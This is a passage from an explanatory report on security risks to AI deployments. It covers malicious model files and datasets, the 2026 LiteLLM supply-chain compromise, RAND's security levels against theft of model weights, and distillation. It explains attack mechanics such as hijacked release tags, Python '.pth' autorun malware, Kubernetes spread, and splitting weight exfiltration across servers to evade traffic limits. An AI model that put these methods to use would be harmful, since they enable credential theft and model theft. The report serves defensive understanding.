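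JFrog sells a scanner that it says removes most of these false alarms, so it had an interest in finding them. But arithmetic makes its figure plausible. Suppose one model in 4,000 is malicious, and a scanner has the error rates that Kellas and colleagues measured for ModelScan. Among a million models, the scanner would correctly flag about 223 of the 250 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 63,000 harmless ones. Only one alarm in roughly 280 would be genuine, because harmless models so greatly outnumber malicious ones.

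Whether such an alarm is false depends partly on the scanner's purpose. Hugging Face's documentation page *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model weights is not always malicious. Protect AI accepts this but still wants users to know that the code is there. A warning about any code at all is useful to a company like the insurer, which could choose another model, but a researcher who needs that particular model has to find out what the code does.

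People have continued to find malicious models that the scanners on Hugging Face had missed. ReversingLabs reported two in early 2025, and in a press release JFrog (2025) reported 25 that no other scanner on the site had identified. A clean scan therefore lowers the risk of loading a file but does not show that the file is safe.

### Why datasets can carry code

A program has to find a dataset's files, unpack them and turn them into rows, and the dataset's publisher may be able to influence that program. A dataset may still seem safer than a model because people think of it as rows of text or pictures.

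The most direct way to deliver malware through a dataset is a loader script, a Python program that a publisher supplies to read files with an unusual layout. Anyone who loads the dataset through the script runs the publisher's code on their own machine. The attack only requires a user or service to agree to run the script, not a flaw in the software.

Configuration templates are a less obvious carrier of malware. A template is text with blanks that a program fills in, such as a pattern that turns a column of questions and a column of answers into a conversation. Many template languages also allow calculations and function calls inside the blanks. If the program does not restrict this code, a malicious template may be able to call the same dangerous functions as a malicious pickle file. Models come with templates and configuration files too, and JFrog warns that the configuration files sometimes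 contain harmful code.

Some datasets are pickle files or use formats that can contain pickle data. Liu and colleagues found code paths that lead to pickle in Python libraries including NumPy and Joblib, which people use to save ordinary data as well as models.

These attacks differ from data poisoning, which changes what a model learns. Malicious code in a dataset can run and steal the weights or credentials on the machine even if nobody ever trains a model on the data. If the insurer loaded such a dataset for its next round of fine-tuning, the code would run on a machine that held years of past claims. An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a dataset.

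In 2024 Protect AI pointed out that when an antivirus program flagged a Hugging Face dataset as containing a virus, software that downloaded the dataset, such as an automatic training job, received no warning. Someone would have to visit the website to see the alert.

### How far safe formats have spread

Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025, and found that 44.9% contained a pickle file. About 21% offered their models only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. These pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with both pickle and SafeTensors versions had another 1.7 billion, though many of those users may have loaded only the SafeTensors version.

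These figures are now more than a year and a half old, and the share of pickle files may have fallen since. Developers of large language models had already begun switching to a safer format, SafeTensors, which Kellas and colleagues note was used to release Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. But people who fine-tuned these models sometimes published their own versions with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings, which reintroduced the risk.

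PyTorch's restricted loader protects some people who still use pickle, but it also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would block. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some libraries deal with this by switching the restriction off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so automatically when it loads a model, so its users may lose the protection without knowing it.

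Safe formats also don't protect users from malicious code published alongside the weights. A model with a new design may need its own Python code to run, and developers often publish that code in the same repository. Users then have to set an option called "trust remote code", which lets the code run with the same permissions as any other program they start. An attacker could put malware in that code while storing the weights in a safe format.

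Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such code, 1.74% of the 2.1 million on the site. They included important models such as DeepSeek-R1, and almost two-thirds were for text generation. The number of new repositories with such code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

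Siddiq and colleagues also ran several programs that look for weaknesses in code. One, Bandit, found at least one problem in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Most of these problems were minor matters of programming style, so the figure is not a count of malware. The researchers also tried four malware and model-file scanners, including ClamAV and PickleScan, which reported nothing in the code that would run when someone loaded a model. This is weak evidence that the code is harmless, because the scanners mainly examine saved model files, not the Python programs stored with them.

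A familiar publisher's name is only limited evidence that a model is safe. Siddiq and colleagues describe how an attacker who took over a trusted account could add malicious code to a popular model, whose users would be more willing to run it. Account tokens that would make this easier are sometimes public. In 2025, JFrog found 524 Hugging Face tokens in published software files, and 454 of them still worked. Some tokens don't allow changes to models, but a thief with one that does could replace a legitimate model without changing its name or page. The insurer can reduce this risk by recording exactly which version of a model it has checked and refusing to load any other version until someone has checked it.

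## Malware in the software a model depends on

The insurer could check every model file it loads and still install malware with the programs that run the model. Its gateway, inference server and web application consist largely of packages, which are bundles of other people's code that an installer program downloads on request. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, which the installer fetches automatically, so a technician who asks for one program may install dozens of packages. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker reaches a victim by corrupting something the victim installs or relies on.

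On 24 March 2026, attackers did this to users of LiteLLM. Suppose that LiteLLM is the insurer's gateway.

### From a security scanner to the gateway

The attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Thousands of projects run Trivy in their build pipelines, the automated steps that test, package and publish each new version. A scanner has to read almost everything in a pipeline, including the settings that hold passwords and keys.

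According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, an intruder exploited a misconfigured step in Trivy's own pipeline in late February and stole an automated account's token. Aqua announced the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but it did not replace them all at once. It later said that the attackers might have seen some of the new ones.

On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to tamper with the scanner Trivy. Projects usually specify a release by its tag, a label such as a version number, and anyone who controls the repository can move a tag to different code. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's pipelines, so projects that specified an old, familiar version got malicious code that collected their secrets. The real scan then ran and produced normal results.

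LiteLLM's pipeline also used Trivy. According to CloudSEK, the pipeline installed whichever version was current, so it downloaded the tampered scanner automatically. The attackers obtained a token that let them publish LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install packages.

CloudSEK says LiteLLM's own pipeline then built and published the malicious releases, but the maintainers say in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) that the attackers appear to have bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly. The maintainers' account is more likely, because they found no malicious code in the main copy of their source code, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the releases to an exposed token.

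The first malicious release, version 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC. Its hidden code ran when someone started the gateway. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with an extra file whose name ended in ".pth". Python checks for such files whenever it starts and can run code in them. On a machine with version 1.82.8, starting any Python program therefore started the malware, even if nobody used LiteLLM. The feature has legitimate uses, and Python's developers have not removed it.

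### What the malware was built to do

The malware first searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud logins, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for AI providers. If it found Amazon credentials, it used them to request more secrets from the victim's Amazon account. It encrypted what it had collected so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a web address they had registered just before the attack. The address contained the name "litellm", so an administrator skimming a network log could easily have mistaken the traffic for the gateway's own.

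The malware then tried to spread through Kubernetes, a program many companies use to control what runs on each machine in a cluster. It sent Kubernetes a request to start a new program on every machine in the cluster, with access to that machine's whole disk. This required only an account with enough permissions to make the request, not another software flaw.

Each new program installed a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to return. The backdoor ran under the name "System Telemetry Service", restarted whenever the machine did, and contacted the attackers' server about every 50 minutes for a program to download and run. Removing LiteLLM would have left the backdoor in place. Trend Micro analysed the malware's code, which shows what the malware could do to a cluster but not how many clusters it took over.

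### How a crash exposed it

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was testing an add-on for the Cursor code editor that depended on LiteLLM. The ".pth" file started a second Python process to run the malware. Each new process read the same file on startup and launched another, until the machine crashed. Trend Micro thinks that without this bug the theft could have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

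FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project owner's account closed a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page as "not planned", and that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with junk. Integrity360, another security company, attributes both to the attackers, who were using the maintainers' stolen accounts.

### How long it lasted and how many it reached

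LiteLLM's maintainers say the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes, PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, and Trend Micro says about three hours. PyPI's records are the best evidence, and they rule out the maintainers' figure. PyPI received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, by which time releases available for only 40 minutes would already have been gone.

The download figures also suggest that the malicious versions were available for more than 40 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them, while people and pipelines normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or about 68,000 times in 40 minutes across all versions. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 40,000 downloads.

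Neither figure counts infected machines, because a pipeline may download the same package many times a day, and a company can download it once and copy it to a hundred servers.

Estimates of the number of victims include those affected by attacks on tools other than LiteLLM. CloudSEK obtained records that it says link over 2,500 companies and 434,000 pipelines to the tampered versions of LiteLLM, Trivy and KICS, another security scanner. It calls them "potentially exposed", and one carmaker on its list has 2,242 pipeline runs but no exposed secrets. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) cites CloudSEK for the claim that the LiteLLM attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, which is a stronger claim than CloudSEK's data support.

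Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's malicious code potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and led to the theft of over half a million credentials. These figures cover the whole campaign and come from ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), a transcript of a press conference. In May, TeamPCP claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's code repositories in a later break-in. None of these sources gives a separate count of the organisations that lost secrets through LiteLLM.

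Many users avoided the malware because they had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had told the installer to fetch one exact version. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took the latest version instead. The maintainers' official container image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and everything it needs, also used pinned versions, so customers who ran it were safe. The insurer's technician could still have received the malware by installing another tool that listed LiteLLM as a dependency without naming a version, as McMahon did.

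### Why a gateway is worth more than most packages

Trend Micro says the campaign did not specifically target AI and that it reached LiteLLM through a scanner that many kinds of projects use. But LiteLLM is a gateway, which made it unusually useful to the thieves.

If the same malware had reached an analyst's laptop at the insurer through a charting package, it would have stolen the analyst's passwords and any keys stored there. On the gateway's machine, it would have found the real key to the outside provider, which the insurer's own staff never see. It might also have found the login for the rented server and the keys for the monitoring service.

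Many machines other than gateways also installed the malicious releases, including developers' laptops and the temporary machines that run build pipelines. These may hold few AI keys, but they often hold tokens for publishing other software, which an attacker can use to put malware in that software too.

### Packages that infect other packages

PyPI describes this as a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers, and the attackers use the tokens to put malware in those developers' packages, which infect more developers. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the group published malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services.

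TeamPCP also automated the cycle with worms, programs that spread by themselves. On 20 March it released one, CanisterWorm, into npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. The worm stole npm tokens, listed the packages each token gave access to publish, and published infected versions of them. It infected 28 packages from one publisher in less than a minute.

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) lists a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud among TeamPCP's malware. The worm reached AI software. On 11 May, researchers found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official package for using the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without loading that package.

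The same month, someone published the source code of a version of the worm. Krebs reports that TeamPCP then offered a $1,000 prize for the largest supply-chain attack using it, measured by downloads of the infected packages. The security company Dataminr concluded that the contest was a way to recruit people and buy the access they obtained.

### Arrests, reused credentials and a second poisoning

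In late August 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. The men face 14 charges between them, including unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). Police seized 100 terabytes of data from one address and have not ruled out more arrests. Austin Larsen of Google told Krebs that TeamPCP is a loose community of skilled individuals rather than a gang with a single operator. If that is right, other members could continue without the two men.

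The arrests also did not cancel any stolen keys. In July the FBI had warned that TeamPCP's associates were likely to use the credentials long after the original theft. The Internet Storm Center, which has tracked the campaign, has reported a cloud breach at the European Commission and the theft of Cisco's source code through a breach linked to Trivy. There is less evidence that criminals have used credentials taken through LiteLLM itself, and Trend Micro knew of no public confirmation when it published its analysis.

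On 21 October, an intruder put malware into LiteLLM again. The maintainers do not name a culprit in their account. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed and hid the file containing the key, but they never cancelled the key.

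The intruder used that key on 10 October and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account. The intruder used the token to steal two engineers' tokens and redirect the release process to malicious code. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish, and the intruder used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

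The March attackers had apparently bypassed the official pipeline, but in October the pipeline itself built and signed the malware, so a valid signature would have falsely reassured the insurer. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that official container image tags such as "latest" and "main-stable" also pointed to infected images. The maintainers froze the PyPI release after about 1 hour and 43 minutes and removed the images nearly an hour later.

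The October malware took AI providers' keys from the gateway's own database. Like the March malware, it ran whenever Python started and left a backdoor. Jensen and Wang found that the intruder had also searched LiteLLM's other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models. This intruder wanted the keys that gateways hold, whereas TeamPCP may have reached a gateway by chance in March.

### The torchtriton attack of 2022

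In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public library of Python packages. Early test versions of PyTorch depended on a package of the same name, which PyTorch's developers kept in their own library, but the installer chose the one on PyPI. People who installed a test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December could receive it. When a program loaded the package, the malware copied system settings, files from the user's home folder and SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other machines.

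The victims of torchtriton, like those of LiteLLM, ran an ordinary installation command, and the installer fetched a package they never examined. In both cases the attackers wanted credentials and didn't have to deceive a model. The torchtriton package was an impostor, whereas Datadog Security Labs stresses that the LiteLLM attackers compromised the real project. Checking the name and publisher would therefore have exposed torchtriton but not the malicious LiteLLM releases.

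### What malware does on an AI host

The table separates what investigators have seen malware do from what is only possible.

| Activity | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency | Observed on open Ray clusters and on servers running Langflow |
| Collecting secrets | Observed in many attacks; the main purpose of both LiteLLM releases |
| Spreading | Observed between npm packages and between Ray clusters; the March LiteLLM malware also had code to spread within a cluster |
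| Reading prompts and answers | Feasible for malware in a gateway, but not among the thefts that Trend Micro lists for March |
| Hiding in GPU memory | Demonstrated, with little sign of use against AI hosts |

A cryptominer can be noticed because it slows the model down, and removing it ends the loss of computing power. Malware that steals credentials may finish within minutes, and removing it afterwards does not make the copied keys safe.

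Malware in the insurer's gateway could also copy each claimant's medical report as it passed through. The March backdoor could have downloaded a program to do this. Most thieves probably prefer keys, because they are short, easy to find by their format and easy to sell. Finding anything valuable in conversations means sorting through them. An extortionist might think the effort worthwhile, and the FBI says that TeamPCP has threatened to publish victims' data. A victim might never discover that malware had copied its prompts, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

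Claims about malware in GPU memory need more caution. Security programs mainly inspect files and a computer's main memory, so they could miss code stored in a GPU. Anonymous programmers published a demonstration called Jellyfish in 2015, and in 2021 someone advertised a similar technique on a hacking forum, but neither is evidence of an attack on an AI server. The technique would need a program on the main processor, which a scanner might find, and cutting the power would erase the code hidden in the GPU. The March attackers used a simpler method to avoid some file scans. They unpacked their malware in main memory without saving each stage as a separate file, although the backdoor it installed left a file on the disk.

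## Theft of model weights

An intruder who reaches an inference server through a stolen login or an infected package can copy the model weights stored there. An insurer whose claims model is stolen this way can block the route the thief used, but it can't disable the copy, whereas it could cancel a stolen key to an outside provider's service.

### What the thief gets

Stolen model weights are a working product that thieves can run on their own machines without the owner ever knowing. A provider's filters, logs and bans operate on the provider's servers, so they have no effect on a copy running elsewhere. Thieves can also fine-tune the copy until it stops refusing requests, and pass it on to other people.

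*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, names only two things that a thief needs besides the weights. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

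RAND's estimate of the running cost is a little low for a thief working alone. Holding two terabytes of weights would take at least 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model would take someone who knew how to make the accelerators work together. A state or a large company has the hardware and staff, but a small criminal gang might have to sell the weights to someone who could run the model. The thief also does not get the owner's later versions, or the training data and methods needed to make one, so the copy loses value as better models appear.

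None of this applies to weights the developer has already published. RAND excludes such models because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. There is likewise little point in guarding the insurer's claims model, apart from its fine-tuning.

### How long copying takes

Weights are unusually large for something so valuable. The table shows how long it would take to send the insurer's 140 gigabytes of weights, or a two-terabyte model, out of the building.

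| Outgoing rate | 140 gigabytes | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 18.5 days |
| 4 kilobytes per second | 405 days | nearly 16 years |

The last rate is about 1,000 tokens per second, roughly the text output of a busy model. A server that only has to send text could therefore work normally under a limit that made stealing its weights take more than a year. Unlike most other defences, such a limit slows down even an intruder nobody has noticed.

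A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen usually makes a model only slightly worse, and would cut the insurer's model to 35 gigabytes and the time to 101 days. A large provider is more exposed. If it ran 1,000 servers, each sending 4 kilobytes per second, an intruder who controlled them all could send a different thousandth of the weights from each and finish in under ten hours. The protection depends on the size of the weights relative to everything the service sends out, so it weakens as a model gains customers and strengthens as the model grows. Operators also have to move weights between machines, and a thief who can use that route, or carry out a disk, avoids the limit.

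Experts whom RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal service, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use. Based on the arithmetic, they could both be right about different systems, since a limit suits a research machine that returns short answers to a few people much better than it suits a public service with millions of users.

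### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

A limit on outgoing traffic matters only once an intruder has reached the weights. RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an intruder could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. It based the list on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and on a search for real attacks.

| Category | Vectors | Example |
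|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the owner has not patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting a backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Corrupting machine-learning software |
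| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that the equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through a vendor that holds information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

Most of these attacks will be familiar to any security team, and the great majority have worked against real organisations. Some are also cheap. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

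The categories of attack matter more than the total number of vectors because each category can be a separate way in. Patching software within hours, for example, does not protect a developer against an engineer who takes a bribe. RAND's experts rated eight of the vectors as probably out of reach for ordinary criminals but feasible for states, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may not have planned for those attacks.

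The ratings are rounded summaries of expert opinion, not measurements. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed about physical intrusion, spying and what states can do. Most accepted that nobody could yet judge the AI-specific attacks with confidence.

### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND then divided attackers into five grades by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and described a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes everything in the levels before it. The attacker descriptions below follow *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that reproduces them.

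| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption when they move, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme |
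| SL4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, chips that keep weights encrypted in use |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

The number of independent security layers also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The insurer might reasonably stop at SL2, since few people would spend $1 million to steal a slightly altered public model.

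SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. The claims are also more tentative at the top of the scale. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard operations by leading states, whereas an SL5 system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their top-priority ones.

The experts' ratings also concern one operation at a time. If a defence had a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed with a probability of 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because a flaw that lets one attacker in may also let in the next, but a popular target still needs more than a good chance of stopping any single attack. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year.

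The budgets can also be misleading, because a state that has already bought or discovered a flaw in common software can reuse it at little extra cost. An attack that would cost a newcomer $10 million may therefore cost an intelligence agency much less.

### The first SL5 standard

RAND offered its benchmarks as a starting point for security teams and said they were not a full standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of such a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in March. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier that works with AI developers' security staff, data-centre operators and former government officials. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on work that takes years, such as building facilities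 and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

The standard puts the most important models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in smaller "Weight Enclaves", which run only code that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers can experiment more freely on the rest of the network, where they can send the model questions but can't read its weights.

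The last defence is a hardware limit on traffic leaving each enclave. The developer sets it according to the model's size, so that copying the weights out would take too long to be practical. The draft suggests removing the model's working notes from its answers before they leave, so that the limit can stay low. It also notes that the limit depends on the model being much larger than the output people need from it, and requires other controls if it isn't.

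Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted disks. This makes it awkward to train a model across several data centres, and Thiergart and colleagues say it may prove infeasible. One speculative remedy in the draft is to train in separate places and exchange updates by disk once a day.

The buildings resemble those where governments keep secret intelligence. They have shielding against stray radio signals, double-door entrances that stop one person from following another in, and no windows unless safety rules require them. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

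An isolated network cannot serve the public over the internet. The draft standard covers training and internal use, and a main case is a developer close to automating its own AI research, when a model may be worth more inside the company than on sale. RAND had already concluded that off-the-shelf products and standard methods could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The draft avoids that problem by disconnecting the system, so it offers little help to an outside provider that serves customers such as the insurer.

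### Stealing the method instead of the model

A spy might prefer to learn how a developer makes its models. In a July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights". It covers new model designs, training methods and ways of running models more efficiently. They cite an estimate that such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

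A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but gets only one model. Using a stolen method requires computing power, data and engineers, but the thief can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite training with human feedback, which made language models much easier to use. Someone who stole the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved each one they built.

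Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Limiting outgoing traffic does not stop someone from stealing an idea that fits into a few sentences, and experts at the researchers' workshop said that some of the most important advances could leak through an overheard phone call. The report lists 44 attack vectors, most of them from the earlier study. The six new ones include questioning employees without their realising it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and approaching former staff.

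Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that nobody knows more than their work requires. At the second of its five levels, this is an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. At the fifth, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments, and staff face travel restrictions and may live on site. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, so such rules could slow the work they protect. A developer could choose different levels for its weights and its methods, such as level four for the weights and level two for the methods if it thought the weights were a likelier target.

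### Known thefts and what developers disclose

RAND counted one definite and one arguable case of a leading model leaking beyond recovery: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaked through people with legitimate access, not through a break-in. Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

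The closest case to a confirmed theft by intruders in 2026 is the loss of some customers' incomplete weights at Fireworks. Cornelißen (2026) traces the loss to the second of the company's two breaches in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*. An incomplete set of weights will not normally run. But if a customer had fine-tuned a public model, a thief might fill the gaps with the public weights and recover some of what the customer had added.

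No intruder is publicly known to have stolen the complete weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because copying leaves the original in place and the best attackers hide well. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Developers say little about how well they could resist the theft of their weights. In an early statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI explained that it gave outsiders access through its programming interface so that the weights would "remain controlled". The statement didn't include how strong an attacker this policy would stop. In May 2025 Anthropic went further and announced stronger protection for its weights, including limits on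 outgoing traffic. This protection was not meant to stop states that specifically targeted the company or the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's scale of security levels doesn't match RAND's, which expects SL3 to cope with insiders.

Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft says that this implies no endorsement, and it does not give either company's security level. It notes that the AI chips on sale in March 2026 fell short of its requirements, so a developer relying on them could not have fully met the standard at that time. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some information about their security secret, since a detailed account of their defences would help attackers, but this secrecy leaves customers and governments unable to check whether a developer's security matches the value of its models.

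### Imitating a model from its answers

Someone who can't reach the weights may still be able to imitate the model by asking it questions. RAND's 38 attack vectors include two ways to do this. Both rely on the model's answers, so they would fail if it returned fixed text, while copying the weights file would still work.

Extraction means calculating a model's actual weights from its answers. It is easy for the simplest models. Suppose that a model multiplies each of $d$ inputs by a weight and adds a constant:

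$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

There are $d + 1$ unknown numbers, so $d + 1$ well-chosen questions give enough equations to find them all. A language model has billions of weights in many layers and usually returns words instead of precise numbers. Known attacks on commercial language models have recovered only a small part of their weights.

Distillation means training one model to give answers similar to another's. The developer sends the original model a large number of questions and uses its answers as training examples. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Disputes arise when someone distils a competitor's model without permission.

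At $25 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost only $50,000. They would come to about eight gigabytes of text, which could be sent out of the provider's systems in 23 days at 4 kilobytes per second. A limit that delayed the theft of the insurer's model for more than a year would therefore hardly hinder someone distilling the model.

| | Theft of weights | Extraction | Distillation |
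|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A break-in, which may be cheap or take years, then hardware to run the copy | Small for simple models, impractical for a whole language model | Payment for answers, plus training a model of one's own |
| Fidelity | Exact | Exact for the parts recovered | Approximate, and best on the kinds of question asked |
| Law | Usually a crime | Unsettled, often a breach of the provider's terms | Often a breach of terms, and possibly fraud if it involves false accounts |
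| Defence | Protect machines, accounts and staff, and limit outgoing traffic | Return less precise answers and limit questions | Detect coordinated accounts, limit questions and hide the model's reasoning |

Weight theft and distillation differ legally because of how each is done. Breaking into a server to copy weights is the sort of offence that computer-misuse laws were written for. Someone distilling a model may have bought every answer as a customer, and American courts may be reluctant to treat a breach of contract as a computer crime.

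In September 2026, American officials and developers accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the labs used proxy networks, fake accounts and conversations collected from other users. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a warning from three American agencies that six companies had targeted models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the accusation, but the agencies have made a similar one.

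These methods make distillation hard to stop. RAND recommends limiting the number of queries allowed from one set of credentials, but an imitator with thousands of accounts can keep each below the limit. If the imitator collects other people's conversations, the provider may see only ordinary customer use.

Software flaws can make it easier to imitate a model. The security company Xint found one in the process OpenAI uses to condense long conversations. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another. Reasoning is valuable training material because it contains the steps towards an answer as well as the answer, so a rival who could exploit such a flaw might need to ask the model fewer questions to imitate it.

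Distillation also reduces what a developer gains from securing its weights. If a rival can get most of a model's abilities by paying for its answers and training on them, even perfect protection of the weights preserves only part of the developer's lead. This applies less to a model the developer keeps to itself, because outsiders can't query it. The SL5 draft protects outputs as well as weights to guard against distillation.

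### Whether SL5 is possible and worth the cost

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national-security agencies. Some of its experts thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, which would make SL5 a waste of money. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states, which would make SL5 futile.

Past breaches support the pessimists. RAND lists organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, including American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. The Iranian case is a poor guide to the theft of weights, though, because the attackers had to get a small program into an isolated site, where it damaged equipment. A thief has to get a very large file out, which is much harder when there is a physical limit on traffic. The leaks from intelligence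 agencies are more worrying, because someone with access could carry the weights out on a two-terabyte drive in a pocket. SL5 would depend on guards, searches and the loyalty of staff as much as on its network.

Thiergart and colleagues say in their draft that they do not know whether a private company can vet people for loyalty well enough without the government's powers. They also doubt whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links from a leading state. These gaps are serious, but they concern parts of the design, and developers can build the rest while researchers work on them.

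Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether the benefit of strict security for algorithmic insights justified the disruption in a particular organisation. Neither side generally denied that such security was needed or that it was expensive. In the earlier study, some experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

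Whether a model is worth the expense of stealing depends mainly on what it can do. A thief with purely commercial motives would not spend $1 billion to steal a model that cost $200 million to train, particularly if a published model would match it within a year. A state might pay that much for a model that could carry out AI research, since thousands of copies could help the state build the next model. Building its own successor would also remove one of the thief's main handicaps, the lack of later versions.

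Secure buildings and new chips take years, so a developer has to start preparing before such a model exists. The case for preparing now is therefore stronger than the case for operating at SL5 now. Preparation costs money but leaves most researchers free to work as before, while SL5 would subject them to isolation, searches and supervision every day. The risk is that a developer prepares, then keeps postponing the switch because its competitors have not made it.

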